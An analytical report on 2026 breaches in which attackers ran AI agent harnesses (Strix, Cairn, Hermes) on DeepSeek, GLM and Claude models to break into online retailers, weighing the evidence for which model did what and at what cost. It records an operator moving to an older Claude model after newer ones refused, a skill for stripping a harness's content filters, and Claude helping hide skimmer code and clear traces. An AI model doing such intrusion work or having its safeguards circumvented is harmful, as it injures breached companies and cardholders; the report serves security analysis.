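# The use of DeepSeek, Kimi and an older Claude model in the 2026 AI-agent website breaches

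## The breaches and the two reports on them

In September and October 2026, two computer security firms published reports on attackers who used artificial intelligence to do almost all the work of breaking into company websites. The attackers chose targets and typed a few lines of instructions in Chinese. Software agents then searched each site for weaknesses and exploited any they found, sometimes working for most of a day. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), from the Israeli firm Gambit Security, reported break-ins at 27 or more companies over six days in September. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), published four weeks later by the firm NorForge, described a larger operation, which Reuters said had hit more than 100 companies.

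Agents of this kind run on language models, and Gambit's attacker bought access to several, including some from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. The attacker also used an older version of Claude, from the American company Anthropic, after newer models had refused. DeepSeek and Claude also appear in the NorForge case, and some accounts add Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Agents, harnesses and models

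A language model takes in text and produces text. It needs other software, called the harness, to visit a website or run a program. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model selects, and returns the result as text. It repeats this cycle for hours if necessary. The model and harness together make an AI agent, which PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes as a system that works on its own to handle tasks for people, such as booking travel. The operator is the person who sets the targets and writes the instructions.

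The harness and the model are separate, so an operator can keep the harness and change the model inside it. This matters because models differ in which requests they will carry out. Developers train many models to refuse certain requests. They can also add safeguards around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks on account holders, and bans.

How much of this a developer can enforce depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a company's servers and customers reach it over the internet, so the company can monitor traffic and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behavior, then run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model can be both open-weight and hosted. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released weights for download and also sell access to their models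 on servers, and other companies host copies. Claude is available only as a hosted model.

Model routers are another kind of business between the attacker and the models. They sell access to many companies' models through a single account. Gambit's operator used OpenRouter, one of the best-known routers. A router's customer can change suppliers by picking another model from a list.

The operator in Gambit's report ran three open-source harnesses: Strix, Cairn and Hermes. Strix is a tool for penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their systems and report the holes. The operator used it to look for vulnerabilities, then used Cairn to attempt the break-in. Hermes is a general-purpose agent with a lasting memory, a searchable archive of its past sessions, scheduled jobs, a web console, and a library of "skills", reusable instructions that the agent can write and edit. The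 operator used it to launch and steer jobs and to decide what to do once inside. Hermes had 121 skills on the recovered server, 78 of which Sela classed as attack skills.

Both cases used the Cairn harness, which the two firms describe differently. Sela calls it an autonomous penetration testing engine that takes a web domain and an objective, such as administrator access, and runs until it succeeds, times out or somebody stops it. Snorre considers that label not entirely accurate because nothing in Cairn's design is specific to hacking. The project's own description is "general-purpose problem-solving engine", which Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026) quotes from The Verge. Cairn's author has said publicly that hacking was never its purpose.

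Cairn treats every task as a project with a starting point, called the origin, and a defined end, called the goal. The agents alternate between recording facts, which are things they have found out, and intents, which are what they will try next. Facts go onto a blackboard that all the agents on the project share, and the operator can add hints to it. Cairn draws the project as a graph running from origin to goal, though only some branches reach the goal.

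Cairn shows all of this on a web page called a panel. An operator who forgets to put a password on the panel makes the attack public, including the instructions, the findings and often the victim's passwords. NorForge's investigation depended on that mistake.

### The Gambit campaign

Gambit's report drew on a different source, the operator's staging server, which held tools, logs and stolen data. Its threat intelligence team recovered the server and used it to reconstruct what happened. Eyal Sela, the team's director, published the interim report on 22 September 2026, while the campaign was still going on.

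The activity goes back to July. Between 23 and 31 August, the operator ran Strix 146 times against 138 hosts. These scans totalled 633 hours over a 195-hour period, so on average a little over three ran at once. The operator used some of the resulting reports as the starting point for Cairn. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects, and Sela counted at least 27 companies that were compromised to some degree in those six days. Getting in usually took less than a day and often only a few hours.

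Most of the targets were online retailers, but the operator also gained some level of access to a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline and a large industrial supplies distributor, as well as an online fashion retailer. Gambit did not name them. The operator wanted money. The attackers took the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies, and they installed skimmers, scripts that copy a shopper's card details during payment, on the websites of five. The agents followed a playbook that included cleaning up after themselves, and in at least one case the cleanup destroyed the victim's data, which the operator may not have intended.

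Sela describes the agents as working "almost entirely unattended", and the logs support this for the scanning and the break-ins. But the operator also typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions. Many were only a few characters long, telling the agent to read the report and start, or asking whether there was anything worth doing. In others, the operator corrected the agent's work or told it what to do after it had gained access. This comes to a few prompts per target, which is very little labor for an intrusion, but a person still chose which openings to pursue and what to take.

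Sela is open about the quality of Gambit's evidence, which is of three kinds. Gambit had direct evidence from the server, including stolen data. It could confirm some compromises from outside, because the skimmers were still on the victims' sites or public scanning services had recorded them before their removal. It also had the logs and the agents' own statements about what they had achieved. Those statements are the weak point, since a language model's report of success can be false. Sela says that Gambit checked a substantial part of the agents' claims against the other evidence and found them accurate, and that where it could not check them, it relied on them only together with technical logs, such as a server's recorded responses.

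That approach is reasonable, but outsiders can check only the claims that left evidence, such as a file of card numbers or a script on a checkout page, and those are also the most complete break-ins. An agent's claim of partial access is harder to check, and such claims could be wrong more often. The card figure is presumably the most reliable, since Gambit had the exfiltrated data. The count of companies is less certain, and "compromised to varying degrees" covers a wide range of access.

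The reported figures could also be too low. Of the 105 September projects, Gambit could examine the state of only 48, because somebody had deleted the other 57. Sela expects the campaign to be larger than reported, and mentions at least tens of further victims since July.

In its October story on NorForge's findings, Reuters credits Gambit with documenting breaches at 25 companies, though Gambit itself reported "at least 27". Reuters repeats Gambit's figure of 600,000 cards. It does not explain the difference in company counts, which matters little. Gambit's count is first-hand, but it is a minimum for six days in September, so neither count is a total for a campaign that had been running since July.

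### The NorForge campaign

Gambit's report led directly to NorForge's. NorForge is a young security firm, which *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) describes as Norwegian-led. Its principal threat researcher, Snorre Fagerland, who signs the company's blog with his first name, noticed that the harnesses on Gambit's list tend to come with web consoles, and that people leave these consoles open. He searched for them with Shodan and Censys, search engines that index internet-connected machines rather than web pages. Most of the consoles he found required a login, but Cairn's lacked one more often than the others did.

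Starting around 2 October, he found about two dozen Cairn panels that looked malicious, and new ones kept appearing. He excluded other panels that seemed to belong to legitimate penetration testers, who were exposing their clients' weaknesses to anyone who looked. Much of the rest fell into a handful of clusters, each made up of panels linked by their contents.

The busiest cluster, which Snorre labels AIA0001, consisted of 14 panels with instructions in Chinese and more than 1,100 attack projects. He rates it malicious with high confidence. Its targets were mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, and the operator seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems, to make money from later. A typical task gave the agents a list of targets that a person or program had already built and filtered. It described them as confirmed shopping sites in four countries, with traffic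 between 200,000 and 1.5 million, where software had checked that a customer could place an order.

The dates and victims come from Reuters, which received NorForge's report before publication and examined the panels itself. Raphael Satter's story appeared on 19 October, the same day as the report. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the campaign began on 25 September and targeted e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The operator described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By the end of the week before publication, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours of work on each. That is nearly 60 new targets a day, compared with the 17 or 18 projects a day that the operator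 in Gambit's report launched in the September week.

The counts of more than 1,200 sites and more than 1,100 projects differ slightly. The agents were still active during the counting, so the counts may differ because they were made days apart.

A panel's record of a break-in rests on what the agents report, and a project ends when they report having met its goal. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that Fagerland's team checked some cases directly and found the intruders' access tools in place on the attacked sites. It also gives a success rate of about 10 percent, which fits 100-odd companies out of 1,200 sites, and includes the researchers' warning that different groups of attackers used different criteria for calling an operation complete. It would therefore be rash to conclude from Gambit's higher figure, 27 companies in 105 projects,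 that its operator was better at the job. Gambit's count also includes partial access, and its operator had scanned at least some of the targets with Strix beforehand.

NorForge did not name the victims. Reuters identified the companies from the panels and contacted them, and their replies support part of the account.

- Deere, the maker of farm equipment, said that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed".
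- SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that the intruders had reached a standalone site carrying only product support information, and that it had contained the threat.
- Cummins, the engine manufacturer, said that it was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier runs for it.

SharkNinja and two smaller businesses confirmed a break-in. Deere came close to confirming one, and Cummins confirmed only that it was looking into the matter. The other companies in the data, which make up most of the 100 or more victims, did not answer.

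The replies also suggest that the breaches were more limited than readers might assume from the famous names. Access to a standalone support site, or to a site run by a contractor, is very different from access to a company's internal network or customer records. An intruder can still do harm there, especially if the site takes payments. Reuters reported only that hackers broke into a website belonging to Deere, not that they broke into Deere itself.

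How much data the operator took is unknown. Reuters could not establish it, according to Claims Journal's reprint, and the type of evidence helps explain why. Gambit had the attacker's own server, with stolen data on it, whereas NorForge was reading dashboards. This operator's goal on the dashboard was access, so a project could reach its goal before the operator took any customer records. The dashboards showed, among other things, hundreds of passwords and keys from various systems. An automated checking tool classed 11 percent of them as valid, according to Radar Digital. These give the victims reason to worry about what an attacker could have opened next, but they don't measure how much data was stolen. NorForge also could not see how much the agents used the models, so its figure for the operator's costs is an estimate.

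### One operator or two

In both campaigns, the operator wrote in Chinese, ran Cairn, targeted online shops, and seems to have used DeepSeek and Claude models. The agents on NorForge's panels started on 25 September, three days after Gambit published on 22 September. The similarities and the timing suggest that one person may have lost a server and set up again elsewhere.

The shared tools and language are weaker evidence than they seem, because by the autumn of 2026 these tools were in common use and several other attackers fit the same description. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three groups misusing Cairn alone. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a Chinese-speaking attacker, with known aliases, who ran DeepSeek inside Hermes. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government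 and Education Systems* (2026), from the security firm Hunt.io, covers the second of two campaigns in which Chinese-speaking operators used commercial models. The earlier campaign involved Claude and DeepSeek, and Hunt.io treats the two as separate because their infrastructure, tools and targets differed.

In late November another security firm, SOCRadar, found an open server whose operator had used Strix, and then, SOCRadar thinks, Cairn, to take 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors. The operator ran Strix on DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, a setup similar to the one Gambit described, which also used OpenRouter. SOCRadar has not attributed the theft to any known group and has low confidence about the operator's identity, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). It could be either of the earlier operators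 or somebody new.

The three-day gap is consistent with either one operator or two. Gambit took steps to have the operator's infrastructure shut down, and an operator who knew the method and had target lists ready could have been running again by 25 September. The gap fits about as well with somebody else having read Gambit's report, which also advertised what Cairn could do, or with a second operator having prepared for weeks and started then by chance. The filtered list of shops suggests preparation but doesn't identify who did it. The earliest activity recorded on the panels is from 25 September, but Fagerland began looking only around 2 October, and the operator may have been active earlier on machines that nobody found.

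The differences don't rule out a single person either. Gambit's operator stole cards and planted skimmers within weeks, while the operator behind AIA0001 seems to have been collecting access for later. But one person could do both, since a thief needs access before stealing cards. The accounts of the NorForge campaign don't mention Strix or Hermes, but this is little evidence of a different operator, because Fagerland was looking at Cairn panels rather than the operator's whole setup.

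Neither Snorre Fagerland nor Reuters treats Gambit's case and the Chinese-language cluster as the same. Fagerland cites Gambit's report as the tip that prompted his search and gives the Chinese-language cluster its own serial number. Reuters lists Gambit's case as a separate find, alongside a Russian-speaking extortion gang that Gambit had exposed in August. Reuters also mentions that another hacker Fagerland watched, not the prolific Chinese-speaking one, stole a trove of credit card data. Gambit's operator may therefore have been on NorForge's panels all along, in a different cluster.

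It is still unclear whether one operator or two ran the two campaigns. "Operator" may also be too exact a word for AIA0001, which Snorre calls a group in one place and an actor in another. The evidence to settle the question probably exists. Gambit has nearly 2,000 prompts written by the operator, along with the addresses and accounts on the server. NorForge has the task texts from 14 panels, and at least one panel in its collection showed the administrator login for the machine where an attacker was gathering stolen data. A shared address, key or turn of phrase would be much stronger evidence of a single operator than a shared harness.

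## Which model did which work, and how investigators know

Gambit's operator used a different model in each harness and bought access to all of them through OpenRouter. Sela lists which model ran in each harness. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) lists four models: Claude Opus 4.6, two DeepSeek models, and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Reuters report on the NorForge campaign, reprinted by Claims Journal, covers the models in half a sentence and doesn't give their versions.

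| Campaign | Harness | Model | Work | Amount on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | Hermes | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steering the campaign, hands-on hacking, and what to do after a break-in | 1,951 typed prompts in 260 sessions, about 7.5 a session |
| Gambit | Strix | GLM 5.2, later DeepSeek V4 Pro | Searching sites for weaknesses | 146 scans of 138 hosts, about 4.3 hours each |
| Gambit | Cairn | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Long, unattended attempts to break in | 105 projects in six days |
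| NorForge | Cairn | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code, no versions given | Attempts to break in, from start to finish | More than 1,200 sites |

The last column mixes units, so it doesn't show which model did the most work. One typed prompt can lead to dozens of model calls, so the 1,951 prompts are a much better measure of the operator's labor than of Claude's. For Strix, Sela says only that DeepSeek V4 Pro came later than GLM 5.2, which isn't enough to divide the 146 scans between them.

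Sela describes Hermes, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, as the operator's console, but the operator also attacked targets directly from it. The typed prompts show that after a break-in, the operator had the agent adjust code that was going into a victim's web pages, asked whether the code would stand out, and told it to clear away the traces. Claude therefore seems to have worked on the stage at which card theft happens, and Sela's description doesn't support reading the table as Claude managing while the Chinese models hacked.

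The table also doesn't show which model broke into which company. Some Strix reports went to Cairn, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over, but the prompts in Hermes show that the operator gave vulnerability reports to Claude as well. A retailer could have been breached by either route, or by both in turn, and Gambit's count of 27 compromised companies is a single total for all the harnesses.

The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards* names GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the models behind the scanning. It describes Hermes at some length but doesn't mention the Claude model inside it, so someone who read only that story would conclude that no American model took part.

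### What it takes to show that a model was used

An attacker's server can contain the names of many models, most of which the attacker may not have used. To show that a model did a task in the attack, an investigator needs to connect the model to a request sent by the attacker's software, and connect that request to the task. The usual evidence, from strongest to weakest, is billing records, agent logs, configuration files, the model's own statements, and inferences by outside observers.

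Billing records come first because the company selling access, rather than the attacker, writes them and has a commercial reason to get them right. An itemized bill lists the model, the time and the amount of text for each request. It is very good evidence that a model was answering calls, though it gives little information about what the calls were for.

Gambit reports a capture of the OpenRouter account balance on 25 August, which shows $7,005.71 spent over four weeks. This establishes heavy use of models bought through OpenRouter, but not which ones. The Strix scans that Sela describes began on 23 August and the Cairn projects on 10 September, so nearly all of that money was spent before the work that Gambit documents best.

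Agent logs are better for connecting a model to a task. A harness can record every model call with the tool it ran and the result, so an investigator can see which model the harness called at each step of a break-in. But the logs sit on the attacker's machine, where the attacker can edit or delete them, and somebody had already deleted more than half of the September projects in Cairn.

Gambit's cost estimate of $12,000 to $18,000 shows what investigators can infer from logs without a bill. The agent logs recorded about twice as many model calls a day in the three weeks after 25 August as before. If each call had cost the same as before, those weeks would have added about $10,500, for a total of about $17,500. The total would be near the lower end of Gambit's range if the later calls cost about half as much each, which could happen if more of them went to a cheaper model. To check this, investigators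 would need to know which models received the calls as well as how many there were.

The logs are also the most likely basis for Gambit's pairings of model and harness. Sela explains in some detail how the firm established the break-ins, but states the pairings without saying how it reached them. The pairings are probably right, because they come from people who had the server, give version numbers, and include the change of model in Strix, which an outsider would be unlikely to guess.

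Configuration files are weak evidence of which model did the work. They list the models a harness may call and the account to charge, so they show only what the operator had ready. In the case Unit 42 describes, the attacker ran the autonomous part of the operation on DeepSeek, inside Hermes, but had also configured four other Chinese models: Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. The attacker also made limited use of Western products, including Claude Code, which they ran to check that a connection and a proxy worked. A list of every AI product on that system would have half a dozen or more names, but Unit 42 describes only DeepSeek as doing the autonomous attacking.

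A connection test counts as use in a narrow sense, since the software ran and a server may have replied, but it isn't use in an attack. The distinction matters most for claims about safeguards, because a model that received only a test message had no harmful request to refuse.

A model's claim about which model it is deserves very little weight. A language model generates its name as a likely answer, based on its training and the text in front of it, rather than looking it up. A model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name, and a harness may supply a name in its instructions. If an agent calls itself Claude in a log, that is evidence about the text the model received or trained on, but it may not show which model it was.

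Outside inference comes last mainly because other people can't check it, though it can still be good. A researcher who has watched hundreds of agents at work may well recognize a harness from patterns such as how it names files or phrases its plans. But the model inside the harness is harder to recognize, which is the difficulty with the NorForge case.

### DeepSeek and Claude Code in the NorForge campaign

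Reuters wrote that the campaign "appeared to be using" a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, but did not say in that sentence what this was based on. DeepSeek is a company and the name of its models, while Claude Code is a harness that Anthropic makes, mainly for programming. Claude Code normally runs on Claude models, but users can connect it to other companies' models, and DeepSeek sells access to its models in a format that works with it.

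The sentence could therefore describe different arrangements. Some agents may have run on DeepSeek and others on a Claude model, which is how most readers will have taken it. Claude Code may instead have been the software in which DeepSeek's models did the work, in which case no Claude model took part. Or Claude may have written software for the operation without attacking anyone. Snorre thinks that the group largely automated the feeding of tasks to its agents, and a person or a model had to write the programs that did this.

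The same ambiguity appears elsewhere in Reuters' story, which says that Russian-speaking extortionists used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to break into seven organizations. Reporters have good reason to name the product an attacker used, but Cursor can run on models from several companies, so its name doesn't identify the model.

The campaign's estimated cost can't confirm which models were used. Snorre Fagerland estimated that the campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for their models. That is only about $4 for each of the 1,200 sites, which seems closer to DeepSeek's prices than Claude's, but anyone estimating the cost from outside has to assume which models were running and what they cost to use.

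DeepSeek and Claude Code were plausibly used in the NorForge campaign, but it is unclear whether a Claude model was, and nobody has publicly tied a particular version of Claude to the campaign. The finding that an operator turned to an older Claude model after newer models refused comes only from the Gambit campaign, and the product name "Claude Code" is not enough evidence to apply it to NorForge. A few log lines naming a model, from any of the 14 panels, would be much stronger evidence of which models were used.

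### Where the report of Kimi comes from

The claim that Kimi was used concerns the Gambit campaign and appears in InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news story from 25 September, three days after Gambit published. According to the story, the researchers found that the attacker's agents ran on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and on Claude Opus 4.6. It says the agents looked for weaknesses, gained access and planted malicious code, but it doesn't say which model did each task. InternetUA credits the story to another website, Borgexpert, so it is second-hand at best.

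No first-hand source for the claim about Kimi has turned up. Sela pairs each of the three harnesses with a model, and none of those models is Kimi. Constantin's four models don't include it either, and The Jerusalem Post doesn't mention it.

That isn't quite enough to dismiss the Ukrainian story, because it is otherwise accurate. It has the right dates, number of compromised companies and range of costs per target. It puts the number of American cards at about 488,000, and Constantin says that 79 percent of the cards had American holders. Together those figures imply a total of about 618,000, which fits Gambit's "more than 600,000". The story also cites the network company Cloudflare as saying that the attacker kept setting up new servers. This suggests that somebody earlier in the chain of reporting may have spoken to people involved instead of only rewriting Gambit's page, and could have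 heard about Kimi that way.

It seems more likely that InternetUA confused Kimi with GLM. Gambit names two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and GLM. InternetUA names DeepSeek and Kimi, and doesn't mention GLM. Someone who doesn't follow Chinese AI closely could easily confuse Kimi and GLM, and a single mistake by a writer or translator would explain everything odd about the story's list.

Kimi could also have been available but little used. In Unit 42's case, the attacker had configured Kimi but used DeepSeek. Gambit's operator, who could pick any model on OpenRouter's list, may likewise have had Kimi ready or tried it briefly. That would fit Sela's account, since the pairings describe what each harness mainly ran on, but it would make Kimi irrelevant to how the break-ins happened. Kimi doesn't belong in the table unless a log or bill shows that it was used. For the NorForge campaign, Reuters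 names only DeepSeek and Claude Code.

### When the label on a model may be wrong

The grading of evidence so far depends on each request being answered by the model it was addressed to, which may not have happened if an accusation Anthropic made in September 2026 is true. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the labs of using proxy networks, fake accounts and harvested user exchanges. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one, and it requires many realistic questions. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' prompts to Claude, so a customer who paid for DeepSeek could have received an answer written by Claude.

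Anthropic competes with both companies, so its allegation needs independent support. If the allegation is true, and DeepSeek handled one of Cairn's requests in the Gambit campaign this way, Cairn would have logged a call to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenRouter would have charged the operator for that model and sent the request to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek would then have forwarded it to Claude from an account with no visible link to the operator, and returned Claude's reply as its own. Every record on the operator's server would list the wrong model, and so would OpenRouter's bill, which is otherwise the best evidence available. Only DeepSeek and Anthropic would have records of what had happened, and Anthropic's would identify the fake account but not the attacker.

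The definition of use therefore has to distinguish the model the operator selected from the model that answered. Gambit's evidence is good for showing which model was selected, and this is enough to study why the operator preferred one model to another, because the operator chose models by name and judged them by their results. It is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek's models can do without help, or of whether a refusal by Claude would have stopped an attack that appeared to run on DeepSeek.

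The alleged forwarding probably had little practical effect on the Gambit campaign. The allegation concerns only some prompts, and a lab that forwarded every request to a more expensive model would lose money on each one. A Cairn project also made many calls over several hours, so an occasional answer from another model would be a small part of the work. Some requests may never have reached DeepSeek at all, because other companies also host its models and a router can send a request to any host it works with. DeepSeek could have forwarded only the requests that reached its own machines, and investigators can't tell from a model's name in a log whose machines handled a request.

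The operator's experience gives a weaker reason for doubt. Newer models had refused the requests made through Hermes. If a lab had been forwarding many attack requests to a recent Claude model, some would presumably have come back as refusals under DeepSeek's name, making DeepSeek seem erratic. But the operator kept Cairn on a DeepSeek model for the September attacks. This counts for little, because outsiders don't know which version of Claude the forwarded prompts would have reached or whether the harness would have retried them.

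Forwarding can't explain why Claude is in the table, because the operator selected Opus 4.6 for Hermes by name. It also poorly explains the mixture in the NorForge campaign. Reuters named Claude Code, a program that runs on the attacker's side, and a forwarded prompt would leave no trace of that program there.

No known evidence ties the forwarding allegation to either campaign. Gambit and Anthropic could probably test it together, since Gambit has logs from the operator's server and Anthropic presumably has records of the accounts it traced to the labs. If the text of a request from Strix or Cairn appeared under one of those accounts at the matching time, the label on that call would be wrong.

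## Why the attacker chose each model

An attacker might choose a model because it complies with requests that other models refuse, is cheap, does the work well, or is easy to reach with the attacker's existing accounts. One model can have all four advantages, but the attacker's reason for choosing it affects what we can conclude about safeguards. If an attacker uses DeepSeek because Claude refuses, Claude's refusals are changing what attackers do, but they may have had no effect if the attacker chose DeepSeek because it costs a small fraction as much.

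The only reason on record for either campaign comes from Sela, who writes that Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6 after newer models had refused its requests. The other reasons have to be inferred from prices, dates and the operator's behavior, and there is little such evidence for the NorForge campaign.

### Why Opus 4.6

Sela explains only why the operator didn't use a newer model, and does so in a brief parenthetical remark. Sela doesn't name the newer models, but probably means Anthropic's later ones, and doesn't explain why the operator wanted Claude at all. The operator was already using GLM and DeepSeek models, available through the same OpenRouter account, to search for weaknesses and break into sites. An operator who only needed a compliant model could have run one of those in Hermes too.

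Price doesn't explain why the attacker chose Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists every Opus model from 4.5 to 5 at the same rates, so using 4.6 instead of a newer Opus model saved nothing. Sonnet 5, a newer and smaller Claude model, cost less than half as much.

Ease of access doesn't explain why the operator preferred Claude either, since Claude was as easy to select on OpenRouter as DeepSeek. Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. This could have kept a Chinese operator from opening an account directly, but the operator could still get Claude through OpenRouter.

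The operator probably chose Claude for its ability, thinking it was better at steering an intrusion than far cheaper models, and went back a version to keep using it. Habit could also explain the choice, since there is no record of the operator comparing models on the same task. Either way, the operator put up with some trouble to stay with Claude. They also gave Hermes a skill for removing the harness's own content filters, so they were evidently willing to work to get compliance.

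### What the attacks cost

The best-known cost figures are $25 for the Gambit campaign and $50 for the NorForge campaign. The $25 is roughly the cost of scanning one target, whether or not the scan led to anything. The $50 is the cost of breaking into one company, including the cost of all failed attempts.

Sela estimates a full cost of $12,000 to $18,000, starting from the $7,005.71 on the OpenRouter account. That is a few dollars to a few tens of dollars for each company attacked. At $25 a company, it would cover 480 to 720 companies, which fits Sela's description of hundreds of targets.

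The operator's own cost review covers 101 completed scans, which cost $25.46 on average and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. Together they cost about $2,570, between a seventh and a fifth of the estimated total. Sela doesn't say which harness ran them, but they were probably among Strix's 146 runs in late August, since Strix did the scanning. If so, the average excludes the break-in, which Cairn or Hermes attempted afterwards, and is closer to the cost of finding out whether a company is worth attacking.

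The cost of each successful breach in the Gambit campaign is unknown because nobody has a full count of the victims. If there were 60 victims, a little over twice the 27 that Gambit counted, each breach cost $200 to $300.

Claims Journal puts Fagerland's $5,000 estimate for the NorForge campaign at about $50 per successful hack, compared with about $4 per site tried. Only about one attempt in twelve succeeded.

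Gambit's operator would have needed 240 to 360 victims to match $50 a breach. This doesn't show that NorForge's operator was more efficient, because Gambit's total covers everything the operator bought through the account, including Claude's work after a break-in. Fagerland estimated usage from the outside, for an operator who mostly seems to have stopped after gaining access. The totals also leave out servers, internet addresses and the operators' time.

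| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $7,005.71 | Four weeks of model use, Gambit campaign | Account balance |
| $12,000–18,000 | About seven weeks of model use, Gambit campaign | Balance plus logged call volume |
| $25.46 | One completed scan, Gambit campaign | Operator's own review of 101 scans |
| About $5,000 | Model use, NorForge campaign | Fagerland's outside estimate |
| About $50 | One successful breach, failures included | $5,000 over about 100 companies |
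| About $4 | One site tried | $5,000 over about 1,200 sites |

All of these sums are small compared with what the thefts could bring in. Gambit's operator took at least 600,000 card records, so the models cost 2 or 3 cents a card. With that return, the operator could have afforded much more expensive models. But the operator had to pay for the scans before knowing which sites would yield anything, and all of those cards came from two companies. Price therefore limits how many companies an operator can try, even in a very profitable campaign.

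### The same run on five models

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. An agent reads far more than it writes because a language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time, the harness has to resend the task's history, including the goal, the earlier commands and their results. Providers give a large discount on cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. On a run lasting many hours, most of what the model reads is cached, so the cached price greatly affects the total cost. DeepSeek (2026) said in its V4.1 Flash announcement that cache charges are often a large share of an agent's costs.

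To compare the models, suppose an unattended run makes 1,000 calls, and in each call the model rereads 50,000 tokens of history, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000. The run then uses 50 million tokens of cached input, 2 million of new input and 1 million of output. These quantities are invented, since neither Gambit nor NorForge has published token counts for a Cairn project. But they are probably about the right size, because the run would cost about $20 on GLM 5.2, close to the operator's recorded mean of $25.46 per scan.

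| Model | Cached input, per million tokens | New input | Output | One run | 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.003–0.006 | $0.15–0.30 | $0.60–1.20 | $1.05–2.10 | $1,260–2,520 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.022–0.044 | $0.66–1.32 | $1.98–3.96 | $4.40–8.80 | $5,280–10,560 |
| GLM 5.2 | $0.26 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $20.20 | $24,240 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $36.00 | $43,200 |
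| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $62.50 | $75,000 |

The Claude prices took effect on 31 August, and the cost of a run includes Anthropic's surcharge for storing text in the cache. The V4 Pro prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. For V4.1 Flash, Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) gives the off-peak prices, and LLM Gateway's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* gives the peak prices, which are double. The GLM prices are from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and the Kimi prices are from Moonshot's product site, Kimi (2026), last updated on 27 October. OpenRouter's customers may have paid somewhat different amounts, especially where another company hosted the model.

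DeepSeek charges more during peak hours, which fall on weekday mornings and afternoons in China. An around-the-clock run is billed at the higher rate for at most 7 hours a day, so its cost is nearer the bottom of the range.

On these assumptions, a run on Opus 4.6 costs 30 to 60 times as much as one on V4.1 Flash. The difference is greatest for cached input, where Claude's price is 167 times DeepSeek's off-peak price. Even with no caching, Opus would cost about 34 times as much off-peak.

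The figure for Opus may also be too low. Claude's standard cache lasts five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, and a slow scan can easily take longer. Processing the history again on the next call would then cost about 31 cents, instead of 2.5 cents to reread it from the cache. A customer can keep the text cached for an hour, but storing it costs more.

Opus costs more per token than V4.1 Flash, but it may need fewer calls to get the same result. To match Flash on cost, it would have to do in 17 to 34 calls what Flash does in 1,000. That seems unlikely when the work is mostly trying one thing after another for most of a day.

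The prices also bear on whether Claude did the hacking in the NorForge campaign. On the same assumptions, $4 a site buys 2,000 to 4,000 calls on V4.1 Flash but fewer than 70 on Opus 4.6. If Fagerland's estimate is about right, an Opus model can't have done most of the work, though the estimate itself rests on an assumption about the models. *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news story, has "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" among its tags, but this is weak evidence of which DeepSeek version was used, since an editor could have taken the version from Gambit's report.

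### How price explains the division of work

The operator's division of work makes sense at these prices. In the invented run, a call to Opus 4.6 costs about 6 cents. If each of the 1,951 prompts typed into Hermes led to 20 calls, Claude's work would have cost about $2,400, well within the operator's estimated spending. The operator could afford Claude for work that a person was steering, but much less easily for scanning and attacking hundreds of sites around the clock.

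The reasons for using GLM 5.2 are all inferred. The model came out in June, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that as an agent it rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at roughly half the cost to run. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranks it first among open models on a general capability index. Its ability and price gave an operator choosing a model for Strix that summer good reason to try it.

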